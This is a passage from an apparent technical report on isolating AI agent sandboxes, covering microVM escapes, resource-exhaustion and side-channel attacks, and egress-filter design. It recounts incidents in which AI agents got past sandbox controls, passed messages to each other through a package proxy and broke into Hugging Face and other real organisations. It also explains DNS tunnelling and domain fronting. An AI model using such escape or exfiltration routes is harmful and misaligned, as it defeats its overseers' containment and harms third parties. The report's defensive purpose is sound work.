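The researchers divided the software on the host into three layers. Container runtime components create the microVMs and manage the containers inside them. The device emulator is the VMM, such as Firecracker or QEMU. Host kernel components are modules such as KVM and vhost-net. An attacker can use each layer to make the host kernel do work, but the privileges and limits on that work differ by layer.

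To find promising operations, the team ran a large set of Linux tests inside a container and recorded the host system calls they triggered. They also searched the management software's source code for system calls that a customer's request could trigger. They then examined each path by hand for missing permission checks or limits. They found eight attacks, four on each product.

The researchers tested the attacks on a small local machine with 8 GB of memory and on rented servers with 192 GB, using AWS for Firecracker and Alibaba Cloud for Kata. They rented whole physical servers to avoid harming other customers. The figures therefore come from servers the researchers set up themselves, and AWS may well apply stricter limits in Lambda.

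| Attack | Product | Layer | Measured effect | Response by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-sharing escalation | Kata | Container runtime | A file on the host that runs with the root group's privileges | Fixed |
| Volume-path escalation | Firecracker | Container runtime | Changes the owner of host directories, empties host files, can crash the host | Fixed |
| Unwritten disk data | Kata | Container runtime | Victim's disk writes 93.4% slower (local), 94.6% (Alibaba) | Mitigations |
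| Unwritten disk data | Firecracker | Device emulator | Victim's disk writes 86.7% slower (local), 70.0% (AWS) | Mitigations |
| Full connection table | Kata | Host kernel | 55.0% of victim's packets lost (local), 45.0% (Alibaba) | Mitigations |
| Full connection table | Firecracker | Device emulator | 60.0% of victim's packets lost (local), 50.0% (AWS) | Fixed |
| vhost-net | Kata | Host kernel | Extra processor time outside the attacker's limits | Mitigations |
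| Timer | Firecracker | Host kernel | Victim's processor benchmark 75.0% slower | Mitigations |

The disk figures are for one attacking container on the local machine and two on the cloud servers. The connection table and timer figures are for ten attacking containers.

### Two escalations and six ways to exhaust a host

Only the first two attacks in the table gave anyone new privileges, and neither was a complete escape of the kind PwnEscape made possible.

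The Kata attack (CVE-2022-0358) used virtiofs, which lets a guest work directly with files in a host directory. The virtiofs program on the host ran as root and belonged to the root group. In a shared directory with certain permissions, a guest could create a program that ran with the root group's privileges no matter who started it. The attack succeeded only if a user on the host then ran that program. The developers fixed the flaw by making the virtiofs program leave the root group. Firecracker gives guests a disk instead of a shared directory, so this attack doesn't apply to it.

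The Firecracker attack targeted firecracker-containerd, a separate program that manages containers in Firecracker microVMs. The program ran as root and did not check that a path supplied in a request to create a microVM stayed inside the jail's folder. The attack came through that request, not from code in the guest, so it matters only if customers can control the path. The researchers describe firecracker-containerd as incomplete, and they had to modify its source code to turn on some features. The attack is good evidence that management software needs checking, but weak evidence that Firecracker itself is vulnerable.

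The other six attacks exhaust a resource that all the guests on a host share. They don't let the attacker read another tenant's data or run code on the host, and the harm ends when the attacker stops or the operator kills the guest. But the attacker doesn't need a memory error or unusual skill to carry them out.

The disk attack exploits the page cache, where data waits to be written to the drive. Linux lets programs continue while their data waits, but only up to a limit, which was 20% of memory on the AWS server. Once the waiting data from all programs exceeds that limit, every program that writes has to wait for the drive. Two attacking containers were enough to exceed the limit on the AWS server, and ten slowed the victim's writes by 92.9%.

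The connection attack fills the table in which the host's firewall code records current connections. A few containers opened large numbers of short connections to each other. They filled the table within a minute, and the host then dropped packets at random. A web server in a victim container became unreachable.

The timer attack is the hardest to limit. The guest sets an emulated timer to fire extremely often, and each time it fires, KVM wakes a thread in the host kernel. These threads did not belong to the microVM's control group, so the group's limit on processor time did not apply to them, and they consumed 68% of the host's processor time. The vhost-net attack works similarly, with a thread that moves packets.

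Ordinary virtual machines have most of the same weaknesses. The disk and connection attacks also worked on a standard QEMU virtual machine, but the timer attack failed because QEMU used a different timer.

### Which remedies would help?

Installing kernel updates fixes known flaws. Several other measures reduce what a guest can do with a flaw not yet discovered, but each helps against only some of the problems above.

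A VMM could refuse the offload features that let a guest send oversized packets and packets with unfinished checksums. This would remove the guest-supplied data behind PwnEscape and the two crashes. The VMM has to clear the virtio header or reject the packet, because an attacker who controls the guest kernel can fill in the header even if the VMM doesn't offer these features or they are switched off inside the guest. Networking would be slower, because the guest must calculate every checksum and send many more packets. This would hardly affect an agent that mostly downloads packages and calls a model, but it might affect a busy server.

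**Validating packets at entry** to the host kernel is the remedy Tsirkin was working towards. One correct check there would protect all the code behind it and keep the benefits of offload. The check is difficult to write because the kernel has to find where each header ends before it can check the offload instructions, and headers vary in length and can be nested. It would also be new code that handles hostile input. Firecracker could do some of the checking before passing the packet on, so that an error in that part would be in Rust code inside the jail instead of in the host kernel.

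**A user-space network stack** is an ordinary host program that takes over the guest's end of each connection and opens a new one to the destination. The host kernel then builds its own packets and never processes the guest's headers. Tracekit Box's vsock proxy has a similar effect. It would have kept PwnEscape out of reach, because the guest had no way to put a packet into the host's IPv4 code. A proxy behind a tap device, such as Vercel's firewall, doesn't give this protection, because packets enter the host's network stack before the host can redirect them to the proxy. A user-space stack reduces speed and compatibility, and it adds a program that an attacker can try to compromise. That program should run without privileges in its own jail.

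As another way to avoid the host's network code, Xiao and colleagues suggest giving each guest part of a physical network card. The packets then bypass the host kernel, so a guest can't fill the host's connection table. This requires a card that supports such sharing, and the card becomes part of the trusted computing base.

**Limits on input and output** are the right defence against exhaustion, but they do little against escape. A limit on packets would have slowed the PwnEscape leak, but two packets were enough for the crash. A limit in bytes per second may not protect the connection table, because short connections use very little data. A table with room for 262,144 connections, for instance, could fill up after about 16 MB of 60-byte packets. A limit on the number of connections per guest works better. For disks, Firecracker's rate limiter can slow the build-up of unwritten data, as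 long as the combined limits for all guests on a host don't exceed what the drive can sustain.

Neither kind of limit covers the kernel threads in the timer and vhost-net attacks. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving those threads into the control group of the microVM that causes their work, or turning off the emulated timer and vhost-net if no guest needs them.

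## What can leak through shared processors and memory?

Two microVMs on one host share a processor, so they can leak data to each other even if KVM, Firecracker and the host kernel have no bugs. An attacker in one microVM can time certain operations and work out from the results what the other has been doing. Security researchers call such an unintended source of information a side channel.

### How timing gives data away

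The simplest example is the cache, a small, fast memory in the processor that holds copies of recently used data. Reading from it takes a few nanoseconds, while reading from main memory takes closer to a hundred. An attacker fills part of a shared cache with their own data, waits while the neighbour runs, then reads the data again. A slow read means the neighbour's data has pushed the attacker's out of that position. If the neighbour's encryption program looks up different parts of a table depending on its key, the cache positions it used reveal something about the key.

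MicroVMs that run on the same core (one of the processor's independent computing units) share its cache, its branch predictor (which guesses which instructions will come next) and the small internal buffers that data passes through. Firecracker guests often take turns on a core, because operators such as AWS promise them more processor time than the machine has. Guests can also run on a core at the same time if the host uses simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one core run two threads at once.

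Speculative execution makes these leaks much worse. Suppose a program checks that a position is inside an array before reading it. The check may have to wait for slow memory, so the processor guesses that it will pass and reads the array before the check finishes. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the result, but the data it loaded stays in the cache. An attacker who controls the position can therefore make the program read a secret outside the array. If the program then uses the secret to choose which item of a second array to load, the attacker can work out the secret by timing reads to find which item is in the cache. This is one form of Spectre, a family of attacks known since 2018.

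Address translation can't prevent this, because the victim is reading its own memory, which its page tables allow. In another family of attacks, microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), the processor mistakenly gives the attacker's instruction leftover data from an internal buffer, whichever guest that data belongs to. These attacks don't use the victim's code.

### What Firecracker adds

According to Weissman and colleagues, Firecracker adds no protection of its own against attacks that leak data through shared processors and memory. It relies on the host and guest kernels and on microcode, internal processor software that manufacturers can update. In 2023, the researchers ran published attack programs on a server with an Intel Xeon 4114 processor, both directly on the host and inside Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0. The two Firecracker versions gave the same results.

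One group of programs used Medusa, a type of MDS attack on the buffer in which the processor combines several writes. With all protections off, one combination of attacker and victim leaked data between microVMs but not between ordinary host processes, so virtualisation had introduced a leak. Turning SMT off did not stop it, but the host kernel's MDS protection did, by overwriting the buffers when the processor switches to untrusted code. AWS's recommendations at the time did not mention this protection, although most Linux distributions enable it by default.

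By contrast, turning SMT off stopped most of the other MDS programs, but overwriting the buffers did not, because two threads on one core can share a buffer without any switch between them. An operator with such a processor therefore needs both measures. Virtualisation did stop one program, because it relied on an instruction that KVM emulates for its guests.

Weissman and colleagues ran their Spectre tests with the protections that AWS recommended switched on. The form of Spectre that exploits array checks still worked between two microVMs, even when they took turns on a single thread, as they would with SMT off. A second form, which misleads the processor about where a jump will go, worked between microVMs only with SMT. The kernel had enabled a protection called STIBP, which should have prevented this second attack. The researchers suspect a Linux bug, found by Google, that kept turning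 STIBP off when another protection was on.

These results show where the hardware fails to separate guests, but not that an attacker could easily steal data from a real neighbouring guest. The victims were demonstration programs, and for the Spectre tests between microVMs the researchers turned off memory address randomisation. They also kept the processor on old microcode, because an update would have disabled a feature that some of the attacks needed. However, their attacker did not control the guest kernel, whereas agent sandboxes must be designed for one who does.

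AWS replied that additional measures protected its own services, and Lambda does run with SMT off. AWS agreed that Firecracker alone does not protect against these attacks and planned to update its recommendations.

### L1TF Reloaded

In August 2025, *Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues) showed that one customer of a commercial cloud could steal another's data through a shared processor. The attack, L1TF Reloaded, combines a processor flaw from 2018 with a harmless-looking piece of KVM code.

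The 2018 flaw, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), affects Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. If the guest kernel marks an entry in its own translation tables as invalid, the processor stops translating but may still use the address in that entry as a host address, skipping the second set of tables. The guest's instruction can then briefly use the data at that address if it is in the L1 cache, the core's smallest and fastest cache.

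Cloud providers cleared the L1 cache before a guest resumed and used core scheduling, which lets guests share a core at the same time only if they trust each other. Neither defence prevents KVM from running on one thread of a core while the guest runs on the other. Weissman and colleagues had not considered this case because they reasoned that the host runs only after a guest exits.

L1TF Reloaded uses a guest with two virtual processors on the same core. One sends KVM a request that makes it speculatively read past the end of an array, which brings a chosen piece of host memory into the L1 cache. The other reads that memory through L1TF. The KVM code contained only the first half of a Spectre leak, an array check followed by a read. Such code is extremely common, and Google had already tried to remove all of it from KVM in 2020.

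The researchers rented whole servers from Google and AWS, so that only their own virtual machines were at risk. On Google's N1 machines, they stole a web server's private key from another virtual machine in 25 of 28 attempts. The attack read about one byte per second and took 14.2 hours on average. Finding the KVM array in memory took most of that time, and reading the key took less than half an hour. Ten more attempts on a very busy server all succeeded. Over several months, neither company's monitoring detected the attacks.

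On AWS's C5 machines, the same method leaked data from the host but none from other guests. AWS removes guests' memory from the host kernel's address space, so an attacker can't make KVM load it. Google responded by adding address space isolation, which hides sensitive data from KVM except when KVM needs it. According to Hertogh and colleagues, hiding memory has little effect on performance. Linux developers also fixed the KVM code used in the attack, but similar code may remain elsewhere.

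Stopping L1TF completely on an affected processor requires turning off EPT, which is too slow for most clouds and would expose ordinary guests to Januscape and similar flaws.

The researchers did not test Firecracker, but the attack relies on KVM and the processor, so changing the VMM probably makes little difference. The host's settings matter much more. The researchers concluded that if the host turned SMT off and cleared the L1 cache every time a guest resumed, an attacker using L1TF could read only their own data. Linux often uses a faster setting that skips some of these clearings. Newer processors don't have the flaw, but older ones remain in use. Four of AWS's ten general-purpose Intel machine types and four of Google's twenty might run on affected processors.

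### VMScape

VMScape (CVE-2025-40300), which researchers from ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, targets the VMM instead of the host kernel. The guest trains the branch predictor so that the VMM speculatively runs the wrong code after a VM exit. Linux already cleared the predictor when switching between processes to protect them from each other, but KVM can return control to the VMM without such a switch, so the guest's training stayed in place.

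A guest could read memory from an unmodified QEMU process on an AMD Zen 4 host at 32 bytes per second, according to the paper's abstract, reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering (2025). SC Media reports 98.7% accuracy and a 43% success rate. Leaking a disk encryption key took 128 seconds, enough time to read about 4 KB at that rate, and the whole attack took less than 13 minutes.

This flaw affects many more processors than L1TF does. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists AMD's Zen series, a related family from the Chinese company Hygon, and several Intel generations, including Alder Lake and newer. The fix clears the branch predictor after a guest runs and before the VMM runs. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* estimates the typical slowdown at about 1%. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* warns of a larger slowdown for workloads that often need the VMM, which could include an agent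 that constantly uses its disk. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) suggests faster alternatives for some Intel processors.

Ubuntu's *VMSCAPE* (2025) describes QEMU as only one example of an affected program, so Firecracker operators need the fix too. A leak would probably do them less harm, however, because most of the data in a Firecracker process belongs to the guest it serves. A leak becomes serious if the operator gives the process a secret that the guest shouldn't have, such as a disk encryption key.

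If SMT is on, the host needs STIBP or an equivalent Intel feature in addition to the VMScape fix, to stop one thread from influencing the other's branch predictions. Linux also doesn't report VMScape or apply the fix when it is running in a virtual machine, because its developers expect the underlying hypervisor to be protected already. A company that runs Firecracker on rented virtual machines should therefore confirm with its provider that the hypervisor is protected.

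### Processor flaws of 2026

The most serious processor flaw of 2026 for virtual machines corrupts instructions rather than leaking data. AMD's *CPU OP Cache Corruption*, a bulletin of 12 May, describes the flaw (CVE-2025-54518), which affects Zen 2 processors, including the EPYC 7002 server series. The operation cache, which stores decoded instructions, did not separate them properly. An attacker could corrupt instructions that run with higher privileges and might gain those privileges.

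This could include moving from a guest to the host, according to Xen Project's *x86*, an advisory for another hypervisor. AMD rated the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10 and the attack's complexity as high. AMD's own staff found the flaw, and neither bulletin mentions a working attack. Servers need an operating-system update, and AMD gives no figure for its effect on performance. The Xen advisory lists no workaround, so operators of Zen 2 hosts should check that their kernel has the fix.

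Three other AMD reports of 2026 describe leaks without showing that they work between virtual machines:

- In April, Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026042081* (2026) reported that a local user could sample data from the circuit that divides floating-point numbers. It rated the severity as low.
- AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026), from August, concerns a weakness in one of Linux's Spectre protections. A researcher demonstrated it on Zen 1 and Zen 2.
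- Also in August, AMD (2026) described a timing leak in the scheduler of all Zen processors, the part that decides which instruction to run next. AMD considers it a variant of known attacks and advises programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

### Shared memory and bit flips

Memory can leak data too. Linux can save space through kernel same-page merging, which keeps a single copy of identical memory pages. When a guest writes to a merged page, the kernel must first copy it, so the write takes longer. An attacker can fill a page with a guess, give the kernel time to merge it, and then time a write to it. A slow write suggests that another guest has the same page. The guess must match the whole page, usually 4 KB, so this attack is better for recognising another guest's software than for finding an unknown password.

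Rowhammer changes data instead of revealing it. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in tightly packed rows, and repeatedly accessing one row can flip bits in neighboring rows. Those rows might belong to another tenant or hold the translation tables that confine the guest to its own memory. An attacker needs to know where their data is in physical memory, and Hertogh and colleagues point out that L1TF can reveal this. The usual protections are error-correcting memory, which repairs isolated flips, and memory that refreshes rows at risk. Both make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

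When memory runs short, the host may write parts of a guest's memory to swap space on a drive, where the data can remain after the microVM has ended.

### The recommended host settings

Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* addresses each of these risks for hosts with several tenants.

| Setting | Purpose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| SMT off | Stops leaks between two threads running on one core | Up to 30% of computing power |
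| Same-page merging off | Stops guests from detecting identical pages | More memory for similar guests |
| Swap off or secured | Keeps guest memory from remaining readable on a drive | Less room to overcommit memory |
| Memory with Rowhammer protection | Makes bit flips harder to cause | Suitable hardware |
| Kernel protections on, microcode current | Limits Spectre, L1TF and similar attacks | Depends on processor and workload |

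Disabling SMT, the first row, is the most expensive measure, but SMT should be off on an affected processor. Core scheduling, the less expensive alternative, prevents two tenants from running on a core at the same time, but L1TF Reloaded worked despite it. On a newer processor, core scheduling is easier to justify, though it gives less protection than disabling SMT against the next flaw of this kind.

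Operators should also check that MDS protection is on, since AWS's older list left it out. Linux reports the status of each known flaw in files under `/sys/devices/system/cpu/vulnerabilities`. These files show the protections the kernel is set to apply, which may differ from what the processor is doing, as the suspected STIBP bug suggests.

### Short tasks and long-lived secrets

Short agent tasks have some protection because these attacks are slow. At one byte per second, a ten-minute session leaks 600 bytes, and L1TF Reloaded needed at least half an hour of preparation first. The attacker's sandbox has to keep running for hours, and the victim's sandbox has to be there at the end. Ending every sandbox after an hour would have defeated most of the attempts on Google's servers. VMScape is fast enough for a short session, but it mainly exposes the attacker's own VMM.

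An attacker can leak data much faster through a software flaw than through a processor flaw. At a thousand packets per second, PwnEscape leaks data a thousand times as fast as VMScape, so most attackers would prefer a software flaw if they had one. But operators can patch software within days, while a faulty processor may stay in service for years.

A task's secrets can also remain valuable long after the task ends. An agent may run for ten minutes with an API key that is valid for a year. Once an attacker has located a 100-byte key in memory, reading it at one byte per second takes less than two minutes. If the key expired when the task ended, stealing it would be nearly useless.

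Side channels matter less when all the agents on a host belong to one organisation, which is why Andronchik and Lokhmakov exclude them from their comparison. They matter more when a company rents sandboxes to strangers. The L1TF Reloaded researchers told CyberScoop that the business of public clouds is "to provide remote code execution as a service", a description that fits agent sandboxes even better. Giving each tenant its own host prevents leaks between tenants, but not leaks of the host's own secrets.

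Those secrets are the most attractive target. Keeping credentials in a host program such as Vercel's firewall is a good defence against a misbehaving agent, but the program may hold many customers' credentials in memory for months, which gives a slow attack plenty of time. Reserving a separate core for the program would not stop L1TF Reloaded, which can bring host memory into the attacker's own core. AWS's method of hiding guests' memory doesn't necessarily hide the program's memory either. On hosts with affected processors, it is safer to run the program on a different machine from the sandboxes.

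## What can an agent reach over the network without escaping?

Even when KVM, Firecracker and the processor all work correctly, an agent whose microVM has an open network connection can upload a customer's files, scan the operator's internal network or attack a stranger's server. Vercel's bounty therefore covered both escaping the microVM and getting past the firewall from inside it, for example by reaching a destination that the customer hadn't authorised. Yibelo, who found PwnEscape, reported a flaw of each kind.

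### Why the filter belongs on the host

A guest can have its own firewall rules, and many programs send their traffic through a proxy if an environment variable is set. These settings restrict only software that follows them. An attacker with root in the guest can delete the rules, ignore the variable or construct packets directly. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that an OpenAI research model wrote its own network code when its sandbox's proxy failed, and probed AWS services for a way to the internet.

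An attacker inside the guest can't change the filtering rules on the host, and every packet has to pass them after it leaves Firecracker. Only the operator's software, running outside the guest, should change these rules. A filter on the host still fails if the attacker takes over the host, as PwnEscape allowed, so operators should have a second filter elsewhere in the network.

### Filtering by address and by name

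The simplest egress filter compares each packet's destination address, protocol and port with a list. It works for any traffic, encrypted or not, and is the best way to block whole ranges, such as the private addresses that companies use internally. But large hosting companies put thousands of sites behind the same addresses, and the filter can't distinguish between them. An operator who allows those addresses so that an agent can reach one site also allows all the others, and an attacker can rent a site there in minutes.

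Programs usually get an address from a DNS resolver, a server that translates names such as example.com into IP addresses. The operator can have the host answer these lookups and refuse any name that isn't on a list of allowed names. This control covers every name the guest looks up, but not the connections that follow. A program that already has an address doesn't need a lookup, so DNS control can't replace the other filters.

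Blocking connections but leaving DNS open is just as dangerous, because the agent can send data out in its lookups. If an attacker owns attacker.example and runs its DNS server, the agent can look up a name that contains 200 characters of encoded data and ends in attacker.example. The resolver forwards the query to the attacker's server, which records the data. At 5 bits per character, each lookup carries 125 bytes, so a typical API key fits in one lookup and a 1 MB file takes 8,000.

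*Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) demonstrated this technique, called DNS tunnelling, in the sandbox of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents. Vercel warns of a similar gap in its documentation. If a customer allows address ranges but no domains, the sandbox can look up any domain name, even if all the ranges are private.

A domain filter such as Vercel's checks each connection by reading the server name in its unencrypted opening message. The guest writes that name, so an attacker could fill in an allowed one and send the message to a different server. The filter can prevent this by looking up the address for that name itself and connecting only to that address. It should also check the address against the blocked ranges, because whoever controls an allowed domain can point it at a machine inside the operator's network.

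The filter can't see the encrypted part of the request, where the site's name appears again. In domain fronting, the attacker puts an allowed name in the opening message and another site's name in the encrypted part. If the same hosting company serves both sites and doesn't compare the names, the request reaches a site the operator never allowed. Vercel says that many hosting companies reject such requests, but that its firewall doesn't prevent them by default. It advises customers to allow narrow, single-purpose names. According to Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, the security start-up AIR reported in October 2026 that data could also get past Vercel's filter through an approved server, and said that Vercel needed time to work out a fix.

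Combining firewall rules can also weaken them. In Vercel's firewall, a connection to an allowed address range doesn't have to satisfy the domain list, so a customer who allows a very broad range to get one program working effectively disables the list.

Providers also differ in what happens when the customer has not listed any allowed hosts. Cloudflare (2026) describes sandboxes that block every host not on the customer's list, but only once the customer has set one. Vercel blocks all traffic when a custom policy is empty. This is safer, since Tuttle names an empty list that allows all traffic as one of the mistakes behind recent bypasses.

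### Reading and changing requests

To control more than the server's name, the filter has to decrypt the traffic. In TLS interception, the filter answers the guest in the server's place, checks the decrypted request and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. The guest must trust the certificates the filter issues. Vercel creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, and E2B adds its own certificate authority to the guest's trusted list.

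A filter that decrypts traffic can read the path, method, headers and contents of each request, so it can allow downloads from a site and refuse uploads. It can't reliably determine what an allowed request is for, because an agent can encrypt a secret or hide it in an ordinary-looking bug report. Interception breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate. It also adds complicated code that reads hostile data and holds other people's traffic unencrypted, which is a good reason to intercept only the domains that need it, as Vercel does.

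In Vercel's firewall, the condition in an interception rule, such as "POST requests to paths under /v1/", only selects the requests that the rule's action applies to. Other requests go through to the allowed domain unchanged unless the customer adds a final rule that rejects them.

**Package proxies** let a guest install software without direct internet access. The guest requests a package from the proxy, which fetches it from the public registry or supplies a stored copy. The proxy can check each package's name and version and refuse any the operator hasn't approved, but a malicious package with an approved name will still get through. The proxy itself has internet access, so a flaw in it may give the guest that access too.

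**Credential brokers**, such as the one in Vercel's firewall, add keys to requests outside the guest, and only if the request is going to the right destination, so the agent has no key to copy. If a program requires a key, the operator can supply a substitute. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a broker that issues a token for the sandbox in place of each provider's key.

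A broker doesn't stop the agent from misusing the key during the task. If the key allows repositories to be deleted, the agent can delete one by sending the right request, so the key needs narrow permissions. The operator should also avoid adding keys to requests for any service that repeats request headers in its replies, because the reply would give the key to the guest.

### How OpenAI's package proxy failed

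In July 2026, agents running OpenAI models got out of a test environment with no direct internet connection and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent ran in a container and installed packages through an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package proxy. The tests measured how well models could exploit software flaws. Some tasks were apparently impossible, and agents that got stuck on them began to explore what else they could reach.

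The proxy first gave the agents a way to reach each other. They shared one credential, and Artifactory did not keep its users' activity separate. With only the permissions needed to install packages, an agent could create a directory whose name was a message, and other agents could read it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Exchanging messages this way didn't require a software flaw, and an egress filter would not block it because every agent was contacting a permitted destination.

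The proxy also gave the agents access to the internet. On 26 May, agents in training had already succeeded with server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request that the attacker has chosen. A month later, other agents used an unknown flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential.

OpenAI took the compromised installation offline on 5 July. It blocked the vulnerable paths, removed the shared credential from new workloads, limited the kinds of requests agents could make, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

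On 9 July, an agent gained root in the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked the connection, so the agent went through the Artifactory proxy. A microVM around each agent would have left this route open, because the agents were supposed to contact the proxy.

Once online, the agents found access tokens that Hugging Face's users had left in public, including 14 in a single dataset. They used these tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its dataset workers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion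 to its own tests until 20 July.

The proxy also gave agents a route to internal systems. On 19 July, agents got out of an Artifactory container through a publicly known Linux kernel flaw, took over the machine it ran on and moved on to connected systems. The same day, in a separate test run, agents running a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache and used it to make themselves Artifactory administrators. They then gained control of a cluster and created load balancers that could have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. Operators writing a network policy should therefore treat everything a permitted service can reach as potentially open to the agent.

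OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment, required a microVM for every workload there, and at first denied all outbound traffic. Its new design forbids both direct and indirect internet access for high-risk workloads, and enforces this separately at the sandbox and in the cluster.

Operators who need a package proxy can put it behind an egress filter that allows only the registries, give each tenant a separate instance, and make it read-only for guests. A mirror that holds a fixed set of packages and has no internet connection is safer still, but an agent that needs a missing package has to wait for someone to add it.

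### An open path in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments run by an outside partner, Irregular, had left them connected. The models attacked three real organisations without having to defeat any network control.

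One model attacked a real company whose name matched its fictional target's. Another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which occurred in the same partner's tests and was also due to a misconfiguration. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

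Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had disregarded evidence that their targets were real, but it still believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

A basic check would probably have found the problem. Before each task, a program inside the guest can try to reach an outside server over IPv4, over IPv6 and through DNS, and the operator's software can refuse to start the agent if any attempt succeeds. The check would not have caught OpenAI's problem, because direct connections from its sandboxes failed as they should. Finding that sort of path requires attacking the permitted services.

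Checks during the task help too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model's action and ends the task if the model unexpectedly obtains internet access.

### Services close to the guest

Some of an attacker's most useful targets are on the host or near it on the network, and an operator who thinks only about the internet can easily miss them.

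Large cloud providers run a metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, where a rented machine can look up facts about itself and often get temporary credentials. If a host forwards a guest's request to this address, the service may treat it as the host's own and return the host's credentials. AWS's newer version of the service requires a session token and by default sends it only one network hop, which normally keeps it from a guest whose packets the host routes. A proxy on the host could still pass the token to the guest. It is safer to block the address for guests and give the host's credentials few permissions.

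In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents obtained temporary credentials from the metadata service on Hugging Face's servers. One agent could use them to read information about the server it was on, but when it tried to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets, it failed because the credentials lacked the necessary permissions.

Firecracker's own metadata service uses the same address as the cloud's by default. If it is on for a guest's network card, requests to that address don't reach the cloud's service. If the operator turns it off, the requests go out through the tap device, and the host may forward them. Turning off an unneeded Firecracker service can therefore expose the riskier cloud service, unless the host also blocks the address.

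Firecracker's metadata service returns only what the operator's software has put there, but any program in the guest can read all of it. Version 2 requires a session token, which stops some request-forgery attacks on programs in the guest. The token doesn't stop an attacker who has root in the guest, because any program there can request one. The service is therefore unsuitable for secrets that the agent must not have.

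**Host ports** are easy to overlook because Linux applies separate rules to packets it forwards and packets addressed to the host itself. An operator who filters only forwarded packets may block the whole internet and still let the guest connect to a database or monitoring tool on the host. Such tools often have no password because their developers expected only local users. A tool that listens on all of the host's addresses also listens on the one facing the guest. IPv6 needs its own rules, since rules written for IPv4 addresses don't cover it.

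**Neighbouring guests** can reach each other if the host forwards packets between their tap devices, or if the operator has joined the devices with a bridge, a virtual switch whose traffic may bypass the rules for forwarded packets. Each guest should have its own subnet, and a firewall rule should block traffic between guests. Otherwise, an agent with strict limits on internet access could send its data out through a neighbour with looser limits.

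### A policy for a coding agent

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in one private GitHub repository, acme/shop, and needs packages from the npm registry. The model runs outside the sandbox and its commands arrive over vsock, so the guest doesn't need a network connection to the model.

The policy starts by blocking everything, over IPv4 and IPv6, including private addresses, metadata addresses, host ports and other guests. It then allows three things:

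| Permitted traffic | Rule | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| DNS, through a resolver on the host | Answers only for github.com and registry.npmjs.org | Flaws in the resolver |
| Source repository | Intercept github.com; allow only requests that fetch acme/shop; a broker adds a read-only token for that repository | Hidden instructions in the code; flaws in the filter or broker |
| Package registry | Intercept registry.npmjs.org; allow only downloads; send no credentials | Malicious packages; a very slow leak through public download counts |

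A domain rule for github.com would not be enough, because anyone can open an account there. Hidden instructions in a bug report could give the agent a token for the attacker's own repository and tell it to upload the private code there. A domain filter can't distinguish this from legitimate use. The policy above blocks the upload in two ways. Its filter rejects any path outside acme/shop, and its broker replaces any token the agent sends with the customer's own.

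The filter can also distinguish reading from writing. Git's HTTPS requests contain the service name git-upload-pack when fetching code and git-receive-pack when sending it. The policy allows only git-upload-pack. At the end of the task, the operator's software collects the agent's changes from the guest as a patch for someone to review.

Letting the agent push its own changes is more convenient but riskier. Everyone with access to the repository can read what the agent pushes. A push can also start an automated workflow that runs the agent's code outside the sandbox, with access to other secrets and a less restricted network. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, which made the company's workflow run code that contacted an outside server. A customer who allows pushes should require a person's approval before any workflow runs.

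The registry rule blocks npm's normal check for known flaws, which sends the registry a list of installed packages, so the operator should turn the check off in the guest and run it elsewhere. Some packages also download extra files from other sites during installation, and those downloads will fail. Putting the missing files in the disk image is better than continuing to add sites to the list.

The agent may not need the registry for the whole task. The operator's software can install the project's existing dependencies first, then remove registry access before the agent runs any code it has written. Vercel's customers can make this change without restarting the sandbox. The update can fail, so the software should wait for confirmation before it lets the agent continue.

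## What do disk images and snapshots bring with them?

An operator who puts an agent's packages in the disk image can allow fewer network connections, but then has to trust the image. The same goes for a snapshot, which also contains the guest's memory. A mistake in either affects every sandbox that starts from it.

### From a container image to a virtual disk

Many sandbox companies let customers supply a container image, because developers already know how to build one. The image is a stack of layers. Each layer is a tar archive (one file that contains many others) with the files that one step of the build added or changed. There is no kernel in it, since a container uses the host's. To run the image in a microVM, the operator's software does roughly this:

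1. It downloads the layers from a registry, a server that stores images.
2. It unpacks them in order into one file system, so that later layers overwrite earlier ones.
3. It saves the file system as a disk image, which Firecracker presents to the guest as a virtual disk.
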